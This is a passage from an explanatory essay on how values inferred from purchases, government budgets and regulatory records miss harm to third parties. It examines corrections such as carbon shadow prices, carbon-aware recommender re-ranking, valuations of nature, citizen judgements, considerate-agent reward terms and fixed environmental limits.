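The US Endangered Species Act restricts what officials may consider more tightly than the pesticide law does. According to Choices magazine, officials must decide whether to list a species as endangered or threatened using only the best available scientific information, with no economic criteria. One might therefore expect these listings to show which species most need help.

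Metrick and Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, tested this with statistical models of the government's decisions to protect individual species and spend money on them. They compared "scientific" characteristics, such as how endangered a species is and how distinct it is from its relatives, with "visceral" ones, such as its physical size and how far people consider it a "higher form of life". The visceral characteristics mattered much more. Their earlier working paper, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, names the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear among the favoured species.

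A learner that fitted a reward to these budgets would learn to prefer large, familiar animals. It would give little weight to a rare mussel, even though the mussel might be the last member of an old lineage. Spending on a species also depends partly on how expensive it is to help. A bear needs far more land than a mussel, so a bigger budget for the bear doesn't necessarily mean officials value it more.

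The public seems to share this bias, so it is not necessarily a mistake by officials. Shreedhar and Mourato (2018) point out that government spending and people's willingness to pay for conservation are both higher for habitats with charismatic large animals. Neither necessarily matches ecological priorities such as the number of species or their genetic variety. Using public budgets to check values learned from private choices is therefore risky. If donations and budgets both favour bears, the agreement may look like independent confirmation when the same affection for bears explains both.

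### Harm abroad, harm later and changes of government

A national government answers to its own voters, so it may give little weight to people in other countries. It must also decide how much to discount future harm. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7% as about $1.

The social cost of carbon, the estimated damage in money from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, depends on whether a government counts damage outside its borders and which discount rate it uses. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and estimated about $7 for emissions in 2020, at a 3% discount rate. In February 2021, the Biden administration went back to counting damage worldwide, which gave an interim figure of $51 at the same rate. In December 2023, the EPA published a new central estimate of $190,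 based on a 2% rate and more recent research on damages.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the interagency group behind the interim figure and directed the EPA to consider dropping the calculation from its decisions. In May, the White House told agencies in guidance not to put a money value on greenhouse gas damage unless the law required it.

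The change then extended to ordinary air pollution, which causes most of the harm from a litre of diesel. In its economic analysis for a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It cited the uncertainty of the estimates as its reason, but still reported the quantities emitted.

Suppose that in each period the government adopted every rule that cut carbon dioxide for less than the official figure, and no others. A learner with enough examples would infer a price of $7 a tonne from the first period, $51 from the second and $190 from the third. It would approve a measure costing $40 a tonne if it had trained on the second or third period but not the first, even though the damage done by a tonne barely changed over these years. Real agencies decide on many other grounds, so the differences between the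 records would be less clear-cut.

The records since 2025 would pose a different problem because they include costs in dollars but leave the benefit blank. If the learner treats the blank as zero, every costly rule looks like a waste of money. The learner should treat the benefit as unknown.

A learner that saw only the decisions would also struggle to explain why the price had changed. A government could set a low price because it ignores harm to foreigners, discounts the next century heavily, or accepts lower estimates of the damage. Only the last of these is a disagreement about facts. The published analyses distinguish these reasons, so a learner should read the analyses as well as the decisions.

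Averaging across the periods would make the system's values depend on how many rules each administration issued, while using only the latest record would make them change after an election. Such a change is easier to defend in a government's own software, since voters chose the government, than in a system that also affects people abroad, who had no vote.

### What company decisions reveal

Companies also leave records of decisions with large effects on third parties, such as where to build a plant and which process to use. Suppose a factory could install a filter that costs $100,000 and prevents $300,000 of harm to its neighbours. A profit-maximising company would leave the filter out if no law required it, but would install it if the government introduced a $200,000 fine for leaving it out. An AI system that learned from these decisions without data on the fine would wrongly infer that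 the company had come to care more about its neighbours, when it was still only maximising profit.

These decisions also don't show what the owners value. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that shareholders often care about more than money. Avoiding pollution is often much cheaper than cleaning it up, so shareholders may want the company to give up some profit to avoid it, rather than maximise profit and leave them to pay for the clean-up through donations. Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders should be able to vote on such policies.

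Suppose 1,000 people own equal shares in the factory, and the filter would cost each of them $100. For any one shareholder, the filter would cost the other shareholders $99,900 and spare the neighbours $300,000 of harm, a net gain to other people of about $200,000. She would vote for it if she gave other people's gains and losses a weight of just over 0.0005 relative to her own. So every owner could want the filter while the managers, who aim to raise the share price, don't install it.

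Hart and Zingales add that takeovers can push a company the same way. A bidder who plans to remove the filter can offer more for the shares, and a small shareholder who knows that her sale will not decide the outcome has little reason to refuse. This resembles the replacement logic in the Amsterdam markets. Employees have even less influence over most such decisions, so the record contains hardly any evidence of what they value. A company that does more than the law requires may provide some evidence of concern, but it may also be protecting its reputation or preparing for a stricter law.

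### When public decisions are informative

Public decisions contain information that purchases lack. According to Van Houtven and Cropper, studies of pay in risky jobs suggest that workers want about $5 million in compensation per expected death. The EPA's asbestos decisions imply about ten times as much per cancer prevented. Which figure is better is debatable, but a figure inferred from sales records would be close to zero, because people buying brake linings take almost no account of the harm to mechanics' lungs.

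The asbestos record is useful because the harm was within the EPA's remit, the agency had estimated it for most products, and the law let the agency weigh it against the costs. The costs and the numbers of cancers also varied widely between products. The record is less helpful for valuing two harms separately when they rise and fall together. Van Houtven and Cropper estimated values of $71 million for cancers from exposure at work and $34 million for others, but products that caused more of one tended to cause more of the other, and neither estimate was statistically significant.

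Where the law forbids a regulator from weighing costs, a learner can still infer a risk limit from the regulator's decisions. In the air pollution data, the EPA never regulated a source unless the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk was above 1 in 10,000. This is useful evidence of what the agency would tolerate, provided the learner treats it as a threshold and does not convert it into a price.

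Protected areas give one-sided evidence of what governments value. If a government turns down a mine worth $50 million to keep a wetland, it acts as if the wetland is worth at least that much. If another wetland has no protection, the government may have judged it less valuable, or nobody may have surveyed it, proposed it for protection or wanted to mine it. An AI system that assumes the government decided against protecting every unprotected place will undervalue the places officials have never examined.

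## Correcting the learned values with a price or weight on harm

A designer doesn't have to infer the value of a harm from anybody's decisions, private or public. She can take an outside estimate of the damage and subtract it from the reward the system has learned:

corrected reward = learned reward − shadow price × harm

A shadow price is an estimated price for a harm or good that the market does not price correctly. In the example of the 1,000 buyers, the harm is already measured in money, so its shadow price is 1. With that correction, a system would choose 5 units for each person instead of 8, and it would reject the new, dirtier process.

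### One choice at different carbon prices

For climate damage, the shadow price is the social cost of carbon. Suppose a shopping assistant has to choose between two equally useful products. One costs $20 and has a footprint of 40 kg of carbon dioxide. The other costs $22 and has a footprint of 10 kg. The table adds each product's climate damage to its price.

| Damage from a tonne of CO2 | $20 product, 40 kg | $22 product, 10 kg |
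|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $20.00 | $22.00 |
| $51 | $22.04 | $22.51 |
| $67 | $22.67 | $22.67 |
| $190 | $27.60 | $23.90 |

The cleaner product costs $2 more and saves 30 kg, so it is the better choice if a tonne does more than about $67 of damage. The assistant should buy the cheaper product if the damage is $51 per tonne and the cleaner one if it is $190.

The official US figures of $51 and $190 come from the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) and the EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). Both are for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. If prices have risen by a quarter since then, $51 becomes about $64, just below the price at which the assistant switches products. But the working group's figure for a tonne emitted in 2025 is $56, because later emissions do more damage, and that becomes $70,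 which is enough to cause the switch. An assistant that used the $51 figure without updating it would therefore buy the wrong product according to the working group's own estimates.

The assistant only has to know whether the damage is above or below $67. The EPA's estimates run from $120 to $340 depending on the discount rate, and the cleaner product is the better choice at all of them. The working group's average estimates run from $14 to $76, so with those the choice depends on the discount rate.

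### Why the estimates differ

Discounting explains more of the gap between $51 and $190 than new climate research does. The two reports have one discount rate in common, 2.5%, at which the working group's figure is $76 and the EPA's is $120. One can therefore get from $51 to $190 in steps. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2.5% in the older models gives $76, switching to the newer models gives $120, and lowering the rate again to 2% gives $190. The two changes of rate together multiply the estimate by about 2.4, and the change of models by about 1.6. (The split is approximate, because the EPA also lets its rates vary over time and makes an allowance for aversion to risk.)

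*Updated estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases*, from Resources for the Future, a research institute whose work the EPA drew on, defends the 2% rate partly on the ground that market interest rates have changed since 2003, when the government settled on 3%. The EPA also based its range of rates on observed interest rates. So a large part of this correction is itself a preference inferred from the market choices of people who save and borrow today, a group that doesn't include the people who will suffer most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

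One could instead choose the discount rate on ethical grounds. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (Tol, 2025), a meta-analysis, finds that estimates of this cost have risen as ethical views have changed. The estimates depend more on assumptions about how much to favour the present than on the estimated total impact of 2.5°C of warming.

Estimates also differ in which damages they count. The EPA's estimate leaves out most effects of changing rainfall, damage from extreme weather, and ocean acidification, "implicitly assigning a value of zero to the omitted climate damages". A shadow price based on this estimate would repeat, on a smaller scale, the error it was supposed to correct in the learned reward.

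Researchers keep filling these gaps. Eos' *With the Ocean Included, the Social Cost of Carbon Doubles* covers a 2026 study that added fisheries, corals, mangroves and seaports to a standard model, which raised its estimate from $51 to $97. The match with the working group's $51 is a coincidence. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another study, which puts the output lost because heat makes workers less productive at $41 per tonne emitted in 2025. A designer can't simply add these amounts to $190, because they come from different models and may overlap with damages the EPA already counted.

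The third difference is whose losses count. This explains nearly all of the gap between the first Trump administration's domestic figure of $7 and the working group's $51, because both used the same discount rate and, according to the EPA, the same underlying models. The law-firm post *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024) reports that the domestic figure fell to about $1 at a 7% rate. The working group argued that even a government concerned only with Americans should count damage abroad, because that damage reaches them through trade, migration and political instability, and because other countries may cut emissions in response to American cuts.

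A simpler argument applies to an AI system that is supposed to account for harm to others. If every country's shopping assistants counted only domestic damage, most of the damage from each purchase would go uncounted, leaving the countries in the same position as the 1,000 buyers.

The US government no longer maintains an official estimate. Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the uncertainties are too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public. The uncertainties he lists include the choice of discount rate, which is a real difficulty, and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists regard as settled. But uncertainty about the cost does not make it zero. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule that had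 left carbon out, saying that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero". An assistant that ignores the damage buys the $20 product, which is the same choice it would make if it were certain that a tonne does less than $67 of harm.

Academic estimates are mostly closer to the EPA's figure than to the working group's. Tol's meta-analysis puts the central estimate at around $200–250 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with a long tail of much higher values. (The abstract seems to swap its two units. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so its larger figures, $700–900, must be per tonne of carbon.) The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the three damage models behind the EPA's $190 came from Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, who also published one of the academic estimates, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (*Nature*,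 2022). Tol notes that a fairly small network of authors dominates the field and that publication bias may have pushed the estimates up.

However, in a separate paper, *Meta-emulation*, Tol (2025) argues that studies of the social cost of carbon make different assumptions about climate impacts, discounting and risk from the specialist research on those subjects, and that correcting this raises the estimate. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* describes a review of recent climate science which concludes that damages could be up to four times earlier estimates. For the two products, $67 therefore looks too low as an estimate of the damage, though anyone who discounts the future steeply enough can still defend buying the cheaper one.

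### Charging for the same harm twice

The correction should cover only damage the buyer has not already paid for. If the product's price includes a carbon tax, the designer should add the remainder:

corrected reward = learned reward − (shadow price − carbon price already paid) × emissions

Suppose a tonne does $190 of damage, and manufacturers pay a carbon tax of $60 a tonne and pass all of it on to the customer. The assistant should then add only the remaining $130 a tonne. With the two products above, it still buys the cleaner one. But if the cleaner one costs $25, adding the full $190 brings the cheaper product to $27.60 and the cleaner one to $26.90, so the assistant buys the cleaner one. Adding $130 brings them to $25.20 and $26.30, so it buys the cheaper one. This second choice is right because, without the tax, the products would cost $17.60 and $24.40, so the cleaner one costs $6.80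 more to make and prevents only $5.70 of damage.

To work out the remainder, the designer needs some knowledge of the supply chain and has to subtract stage by stage, because a factory may pay a carbon price while the mine that supplies it and the ship that delivers its goods do not. Ordinary fuel taxes also reduce the remainder, even if the government introduced them to raise money, but the designer can't count the same tax money against carbon, air pollution and congestion all at once.

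If a permit system has a fixed cap that binds, buying from a manufacturer that emits less may not reduce total emissions at all, because another firm can use the permits it leaves. This is the same replacement effect as in the Amsterdam markets, except that here the law guarantees it. The assistant therefore has little reason to add its own price or weight to emissions under such a cap, unless the government withdraws unused permits or tightens the cap when demand for permits falls.

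A designer can also double count the harm if the learned reward already includes some concern for it. If buyers care a little about others and the learner correctly infers a harm weight of 0.1, the designer should add only the missing 0.9. But when the learner had no data on fuel bills, it fitted a weight of 2/3 to drivers who cared nothing about emissions, because they avoided long routes to save money. If the designer adds only the missing 1/3, the reward counts each litre as costing 3, when it actually costs 5 (2 for the fuel and 3 for the harm). Here she should add the full price of the harm, but she can't tell the two cases apart from the weight alone.

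### Re-ranking an online shop by carbon footprint

Shops rarely know their products' carbon footprints. Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026) therefore estimated them in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, which tests a carbon correction on 72,000 Amazon products. They began with the Carbon Catalogue, a set of 866 products with published emissions assessments. For each Amazon product, they found the five catalogue products with the most similar titles, gave these and their footprints to a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and asked it to estimate the Amazon product's footprint.

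They then trained three standard recommenders on customers' reviews, separately for electronics, home and kitchen goods, and sports and outdoor goods. Two of them, BPR and LightGCN, learn from patterns in who reviewed what, and the third, NeuMF, adds a neural network that can pick up more complicated patterns. Each recommender chose 100 candidates for each customer. Vestrum and colleagues sorted these again and kept the top ten, using this score:

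score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × footprint

Relevance is the recommender's prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1 for each customer. The footprint ranges from 0 for the cleanest product in the catalogue to 1 for the dirtiest. When λ is 0, the recommender's order is unchanged, and when λ is 1, the cleanest candidates come first.

Vestrum and colleagues measured ranking quality by hiding one product that each customer later reviewed and checking how near the top of the list it came. With BPR and LightGCN, they could usually cut the average footprint of the recommended products by roughly 70–86% before ranking quality fell by more than 5%. In electronics, they could cut it by 86.3% with BPR but only 7.6% with NeuMF. NeuMF was the most accurate recommender in all three categories, and they suggest that its predictions separate a customer's favourites more sharply from the rest, so re-sorting soon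 pushes the favourites down. In home and kitchen goods, all three recommenders allowed cuts above 80%, and a moderate λ improved NeuMF's ranking. A shop therefore can't use the same λ for every recommender and product category.

These cuts are very large and would probably be smaller in practice, partly because the estimated footprints are rough. Vestrum and colleagues hid the known footprints of products in the Carbon Catalogue and estimated them with a language model. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true footprints was 0.52, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. Averaging the five most similar products gave a better ordering, with a correlation of 0.73, but the researchers preferred the language model because its median error was smaller, at about 59 kg against 123 kg. An error of 59 kg is still larger than the whole footprint of either product in the worked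 example. At $190 a tonne, it changes the estimated cost of the harm by about $11, so an assistant using these estimates could not reliably choose between the $20 product and the $22 one.

The errors also probably make the measured reduction larger than the true one. Re-sorting favours products with low estimates, including those whose estimates are low by mistake, and Vestrum and colleagues measured the reduction with the same estimates they had used for sorting.

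Some of the reduction may also come from recommending smaller products. The two products in the worked example do the same job, but the score doesn't require this. Replacing a television with a cable sharply lowers a list's average footprint, but a customer who came for a television will buy one anyway. Vestrum and colleagues used past reviews, so no customer saw the new lists. Reviews are also an imperfect substitute for purchases, because few purchases lead to a review, and a missing review might mean that the customer disliked the product or never saw it. A shop could settle much of this by showing the re-sorted lists to some customers and comparing their purchases with those of customers who saw the original lists.

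### Turning λ into a price per tonne

λ is a share between 0 and 1, and without more information it does not correspond to any price of carbon. To convert it, one needs to know V, the number of dollars that separates a customer's least relevant product from her most relevant one, and R, the number of tonnes that separates the cleanest product in the catalogue from the dirtiest. Two products tie when the difference in relevance, times 1 − λ, equals the difference in footprint, times λ. This gives:

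implied price per tonne = λ / (1 − λ) × V / R

Vestrum and colleagues limited their estimates to at most 10,000 kg, so R could be as large as 10 tonnes. If R is 10 tonnes and V is $20, then λ = 0.5, which seems to weigh the customer and the climate equally, implies a carbon price of $2 a tonne. The price is $18 at λ = 0.9, which is below the average carbon price in the World Bank's count, and reaches $198 only at λ = 0.99. If R is 1 tonne instead, λ = 0.9 implies $180. So nobody can tell whether a given λ is weak or extreme without knowing the emissions of the dirtiest product in the shop. If the shop starts selling a product twice as dirty as that one, the same λ implies half the carbon price for every product it already sold.

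The implied price also varies between customers, because relevance is scaled separately for each one. If V is $20 for one customer and $200 for another, the same λ implies a price per tonne ten times as high for the second, though a tonne does the same damage in both cases. The mixture of 60% rating and 40% greenness that Kalisvaart and colleagues used for recipes has a similar problem.

To estimate V, a designer needs data in which prices vary. She can then see how much a $1 increase lowers a product's predicted appeal and use that to express relevance in dollars. The three recommenders did not use prices. Once relevance is in dollars she no longer needs λ, because she can subtract the shadow price times the footprint directly. Vestrum and colleagues argue that an explicit λ makes the trade-off easy to inspect, which is true compared with a preference buried in a model's training. But an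 auditor can compare $190 a tonne with published estimates, whereas λ = 0.99 has no meaning outside one catalogue. (Who has the right to set either number is a separate question.)

### Putting a price on nature

A price or weight on harm works unusually well for carbon dioxide, because a tonne of it does the same damage wherever it is emitted. But damage to ecosystems depends on the place. A square metre of farmland may have been a field for centuries, or it may have been forest until last year and part of the only habitat of a frog species. A shopping assistant would need to know which, and product data rarely give a more precise location than the country of origin.

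Biodiversity also has no common unit comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide. Measuring it by number of species, number of individual animals or genetic variety could rank the same two products differently. In a 2022 assessment of how people value nature, the biodiversity body IPBES identified more than 50 valuation methods. It distinguished nature's usefulness to people from its worth for its own sake and from the relationships people have with particular places. Someone who regards a river as an ancestor may well refuse to put a price on it. If an analyst discards that refusal or records it as zero, the valuation leaves out the preference it was meant to measure.

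A price that is right for a small loss can also be badly wrong for a large one. How wrong depends on whether people can replace what nature provides. Economists often describe this with a substitution parameter, σ, which is high when a manufactured good can easily do the job, as a sea wall might replace the protection a reef gives to a coast. In the standard model, the value of one more unit of nature, compared with one more unit of goods, rises in proportion to:

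(quantity of goods / quantity of nature)^(1/σ)

*The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), Partha Dasgupta's review for the British Treasury, reports that between 1992 and 2014 produced capital per person doubled while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. If we take these as the two quantities, the ratio of produced to natural capital rose by a factor of about 3.3. Nature's relative value then rose by a factor of 1.8 if σ is 2, or 11 if σ is 0.5. An AI system still using a price fixed in 1992 would undervalue nature somewhat in the first case and severely in the second. The ocean study's $97 also depends on a choice of parameters of this kind, as Eos explains, and so partly on how well people could manage without reefs.

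Even an accurate average value can lead to the wrong decision when a loss is irreversible. Suppose draining a marsh would earn $6 million. The marsh is equally likely to be worth $1 million or $9 million, and a survey next year will show which. Its average value is $5 million, so a system that subtracts this drains the marsh now for an expected gain of $1 million. Waiting for the survey has an expected gain of $2.5 million, because there is a 50% chance that the system finds the marsh is worth $1 million and gains $5 million by draining it, and a 50% chance that it keeps the marsh and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay costs more than $1.5 million. Economists can add this option value to the price of draining the marsh now, but only if they know that there is something to learn, and nobody has planned a survey for most species.

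Finally, valuations based on what people would pay again give more weight to the wealthy. The EPA describes the benefit of cutting emissions as the sum of what the affected people would be willing to pay to avoid the damage. Suppose building a hotel on a reef would cost a fishing family $500 of its $2,000 yearly income, and a tourist who earns $100,000 would pay $500 extra to stay there for the view. In money, the loss and the gain are equal, even though $500 is a quarter of the family's income and only 0.5% of the tourist's.

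One reply is to weight each person's losses by their income. If a dollar counts in inverse proportion to income, the family's $500 counts 50 times as much as the tourist's, and the hotel should not go ahead. Analysts know how to do this but often don't. According to the EPA, the working group excluded estimates that used such weights when it chose its first interim carbon figures in 2009. Another reply is to ask how much money the family would accept for losing the reef, since its income doesn't limit that amount. Poor people may still accept too little, though, because they need the money sooner. Both methods count the interests of the fish and the family's great-grandchildren only through what living people would pay on their behalf.

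Defenders of valuation accept much of this but argue that leaving harm unpriced is worse. Bernardo Bastien-Olvera, who led the ocean study, says in Technology Networks' *Accounting for Ocean Damage Nearly Doubles Economic Cost of Climate Change* that without a price tag the harm to the ocean "will be invisible to key decision makers". When the ecologist Robert Costanza and his colleagues put a value on the services of the world's ecosystems in 1997, they argued that every decision about an ecosystem implies a valuation of it, whether or not anybody writes one down.

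This reply is only partly convincing for human officials, who can read about a reef and protect it without knowing its price. The IPBES assessment also found that fewer than 5% of published valuation studies reported any use in policy decisions. The reply is stronger for an AI system that maximises a score, because the system gives no weight to a harm that the score leaves out. Even a price half as high as it should be would stop the system from destroying a marsh to save a few dollars.

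Dasgupta's position lies between the two camps. He wants governments to use shadow prices, which he calls accounting prices, so that national accounts show when a country is running down its natural wealth. But he also argues that when damage could make an ecosystem collapse, and nobody knows exactly how much damage that would take, the economic case for limiting the quantity of damage is often stronger than the case for charging for it. A charge set slightly too low could lead to the loss of the whole ecosystem, which is much worse than losing some profit because a limit is slightly too strict.

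## Correcting them with other evidence, other parties' interests or fixed limits

A shadow price is only as accurate as the estimate behind it, and there may be no good estimate for a marsh or a rare frog. A designer without one can look for better evidence of what the same people value, include the welfare of those the system affects in its objective, or set limits it must not cross. The designer can also leave the system unchanged and push for a tax or a cap, which would change the choices it learns from.

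### Asking people as citizens

In the 1980s, the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that people have one set of preferences as consumers and another as citizens. He had asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few had visited the valley or expected to while it stayed wild, and many more would have gone to the resort, but nearly all thought the government should not allow the resort. An AI system that learned only from their holiday bookings would have ranked the resort above the wild valley.

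Sagoff thought the students were being consistent. By booking, a person expresses what she wants for herself, whereas her view about the valley is a judgement about what the country should do, which other people can dispute with reasons. He therefore objected to treating such judgements as ordinary wants by adding up what people would pay to have them prevail.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI training data. Welfare preferences concern only a person's own wellbeing, while all-things-considered preferences include moral and social considerations. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Their answers are good evidence that they would enjoy it, but poor evidence of whether they think the chatbot should write such stories.

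A preference model can learn from citizens' judgements if the designer changes the question people are asked. People who rate chatbot answers often say which answer is more harmful, rather than which they would like for themselves. A designer could similarly ask people which of two delivery routes a city should permit.

Votes can reveal the size of a harm that purchases don't. Suppose the 1,000 buyers vote on how many units each person may buy. Because the limit applies to everyone, even selfish voters count all the harm they would suffer from everyone's purchases. A voter prefers a limit of 5 to one of 6 only if each unit does more than 2.5 of harm in total, and prefers 5 to 4 only if each unit does less than 3.5. If voters choose 5 in both votes, the harm per unit must be between 2.5 and 3.5, a range that contains the true figure of 3.

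This works only if the voters know what the product does to them, and it counts only harm to voters. If half the pollution drifted to a town with no vote, the buyers would choose a limit of 6.5, and a learner would infer a harm of 1.5.

The usual objection to surveys is that people have nothing at stake when they answer. A single vote also puts little at stake because it rarely decides the result, even though the winning side's policy binds everyone. Suppose a clean-air rule would cost a voter $100, and she values its benefits, to herself and others, at $40. She also gets $1 worth of satisfaction from voting for the rule, whichever side wins.

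If 1,000 voters are evenly split, her vote has about a 2.5% chance of deciding the result. Supporting the rule then costs her $1.50 on average, so she votes against it. With ten million voters, the chance is about 0.025% and the cost is 1.5 cents, so she votes for it. A learner that took the second vote at face value would infer that the rule was worth at least $100 to her.

Charging people according to how much they say clean air is worth to them doesn't make their answers reliable, because it gives them a reason to understate the value and let others pay. The amounts estimated from surveys and large referendums are therefore doubtful, though the satisfaction people get from voting for clean air is some evidence that they think it matters.

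A citizens' assembly, in which a few dozen people hear evidence and argue before deciding, may do better. Each member has a real chance of affecting the outcome and can learn how much harm the product does. An assembly is too slow and expensive to judge each of a million deliveries, but it can advise on a city's routing policy. Its members still have to imagine what the harm is like for others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the judgements of those most directly affected, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. For a routing system, that would mean asking people who live beside the main road.

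### Adding the welfare of those affected

A designer can also make other people's welfare part of what the system is rewarded for. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed an early version for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Their agent earns its own reward as it works, and when it finishes it receives an extra amount, which may be negative:

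extra reward = γ × α × sum of [P(V) × V(final state)]

Each V is a value function giving the reward that somebody else can expect in future if the agent leaves the world in that state. P(V) is the probability that V is the right one, and γ is a discount factor. The "caring coefficient" α sets how much the others count compared with the agent.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world where two agents need the same key to enter a factory and make a box. In one experiment, the agents work at the same time, and the first receives α times whatever the second earns. Each step subtracts a point, and the second agent receives a heavy penalty if the first leaves with the key.

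| Caring coefficient α | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent worse off by 1 and the second better off by 90, so the first agent returns it if α, the weight it gives the second agent's interests, is above 1/90. Letting the second agent use the key first leaves the first agent worse off by 8 and the second better off by 8, so the first agent does that only if α is above 1. A little concern is therefore enough to prevent most of the harm when doing so sets the first agent back only slightly. But the 1,000 buyers' purchases imply a weight of 0.001, and an agent with that weight would still leave with the key.

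Too much concern for others is wasteful. In a second experiment, the agents work one after the other. A first agent with a high coefficient pays an extra 12 to leave wood at the factory, although the next agent could have fetched it for the same cost or less. In another example, an agent with a coefficient of 10 spends 50 on a fence to protect a neighbour's flowers, though the neighbour loses only 20 when someone walks on them.

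The formula can also underweight harms that many people share. Probabilities add up to 1, so if each V belongs to a different person and all are equally likely, the extra reward depends on people's average welfare, not their total welfare. Suppose one more unit of the polluting product causes a total harm of 3, spread over 1,000 people. This lowers the average by 0.003. With α at 1 and no discounting, the agent would give the harm a weight of 0.001, the same weight the designer was trying to correct. Another version of the formula avoids this by giving each person a separate coefficient and adding the results.

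Alamdari and colleagues mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources of realistic value functions, but do not settle the question. For adults who make their own choices, estimating these functions may be easier than measuring drivers' concern for strangers, because it requires only evidence of how much each person minds harm to herself. The extra rent someone pays to live on a quieter street is such evidence, but it also depends on her income, and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

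The result also depends on the baseline. One variant penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but doesn't reward it for leaving them better off. This discourages the agent from polluting a clean river but gives it no reason to clean up one that was already polluted.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to AI systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. It suggests giving larger coefficients to people who are worse off, or letting group members vote on a shared value function. It reports no new experiments, so its evidence for the formula still comes from a few simulated agents in small grids.

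Future people cannot vote or pay rent, so somebody has to guess what they will value. Alamdari and colleagues partly avoid this by rewarding the agent for what others will still be able to do. Future residents might want to drink from an aquifer, irrigate fields with it or build houses above it. Draining it removes the first two options, and a system can count that as a loss without knowing which they would have chosen. But someone still has to list the options and decide how likely each one is.

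Ecosystems are harder still, because a river has no preferences to estimate. The 2021 paper includes the climate and waterways among the things an agent should consider, but a river's value function can only record what some person thinks is good for it. A 2017 New Zealand law made the Whanganui River a legal person and provides for two people to speak for it, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. Similarly naming guardians for an AI system's value functions would let other people see whose judgement the functions reflect and challenge it, though that judgement could still be wrong.

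### Norms and fixed limits

A designer can rule out some harms instead of weighing them against benefits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate them. On their account, a good assistant respects its user's autonomy, doesn't pretend to know exactly what the user wants, and serves the user only within limits that prevent "unreasonable externalities" for other people.

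This requires less information than adding up everyone's welfare, because the system only has to learn a limited set of rules. It also depends less on goodwill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that any company realistically able to build an AI system that impartially served all of humanity would have no incentive to do so, whereas self-interested companies might accept common rules that benefit them all.

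However, a standard for single actions can miss harm that builds up. Each unit of the polluting product does 0.003 of harm to each person, which hardly anyone would call unreasonable. The assistants of all 1,000 people would therefore let them buy 8 units each, and everyone would suffer 24 of harm. A limit of 5 units per person would prevent this, but the negotiators would need the same estimate of the harm to choose that limit as they would to set a price.

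Another objection, which Kazeev and Phan (2026) raise against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in *Position*, is that people with harmful values may negotiate harmful standards. They propose a minimum standard that no negotiation can weaken. The system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. They argue that each part of this standard has a test other than popularity. For example, one can compare a system's factual claims with reality, even where most people believe something else.

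The floor does surprisingly little for the environment. Kazeev and Phan list "growth versus conservation" among the disagreements in which neither side is plainly correct and an AI system should adapt to the people it serves. A shopping assistant could not lie about a product's carbon footprint, but it could recommend the dirtier product. A manufacturing system could adopt the process that saves 1 and adds 4 of harm wherever the law allowed it. (They say that safety boundaries against lawful but harmful outputs should remain, but do not say whether these would cover pollution.)

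By contrast, Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, wants designers to treat the limits of ecosystems as constraints from the start. Before building a system for a complex environmental problem, they should map what it will affect and explain how it is supposed to help. After release, they should watch for side effects and have a plan for withdrawing it. She considers ordinary testing enough for well-defined problems, such as turning the turbines in a wind farm to produce more energy.

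Pérez-Ortiz's example of self-driving cars shows why the limit has to apply to the right quantity. She cites an estimate that autonomy cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average, and other estimates that cheaper and easier travel would increase driving by 2% to 47%. If the 21% reduction is per mile, total emissions would fall by about 19% with 2% more driving and rise by about 16% with 47% more. A system that met a limit on emissions per mile could therefore still increase total emissions. She predicts that in complex settings like this, AI systems built for narrow objectives are more likely to increase instability than to reduce it. She describes how researchers could test this, for instance by measuring rebound effects, but has not tested it herself.

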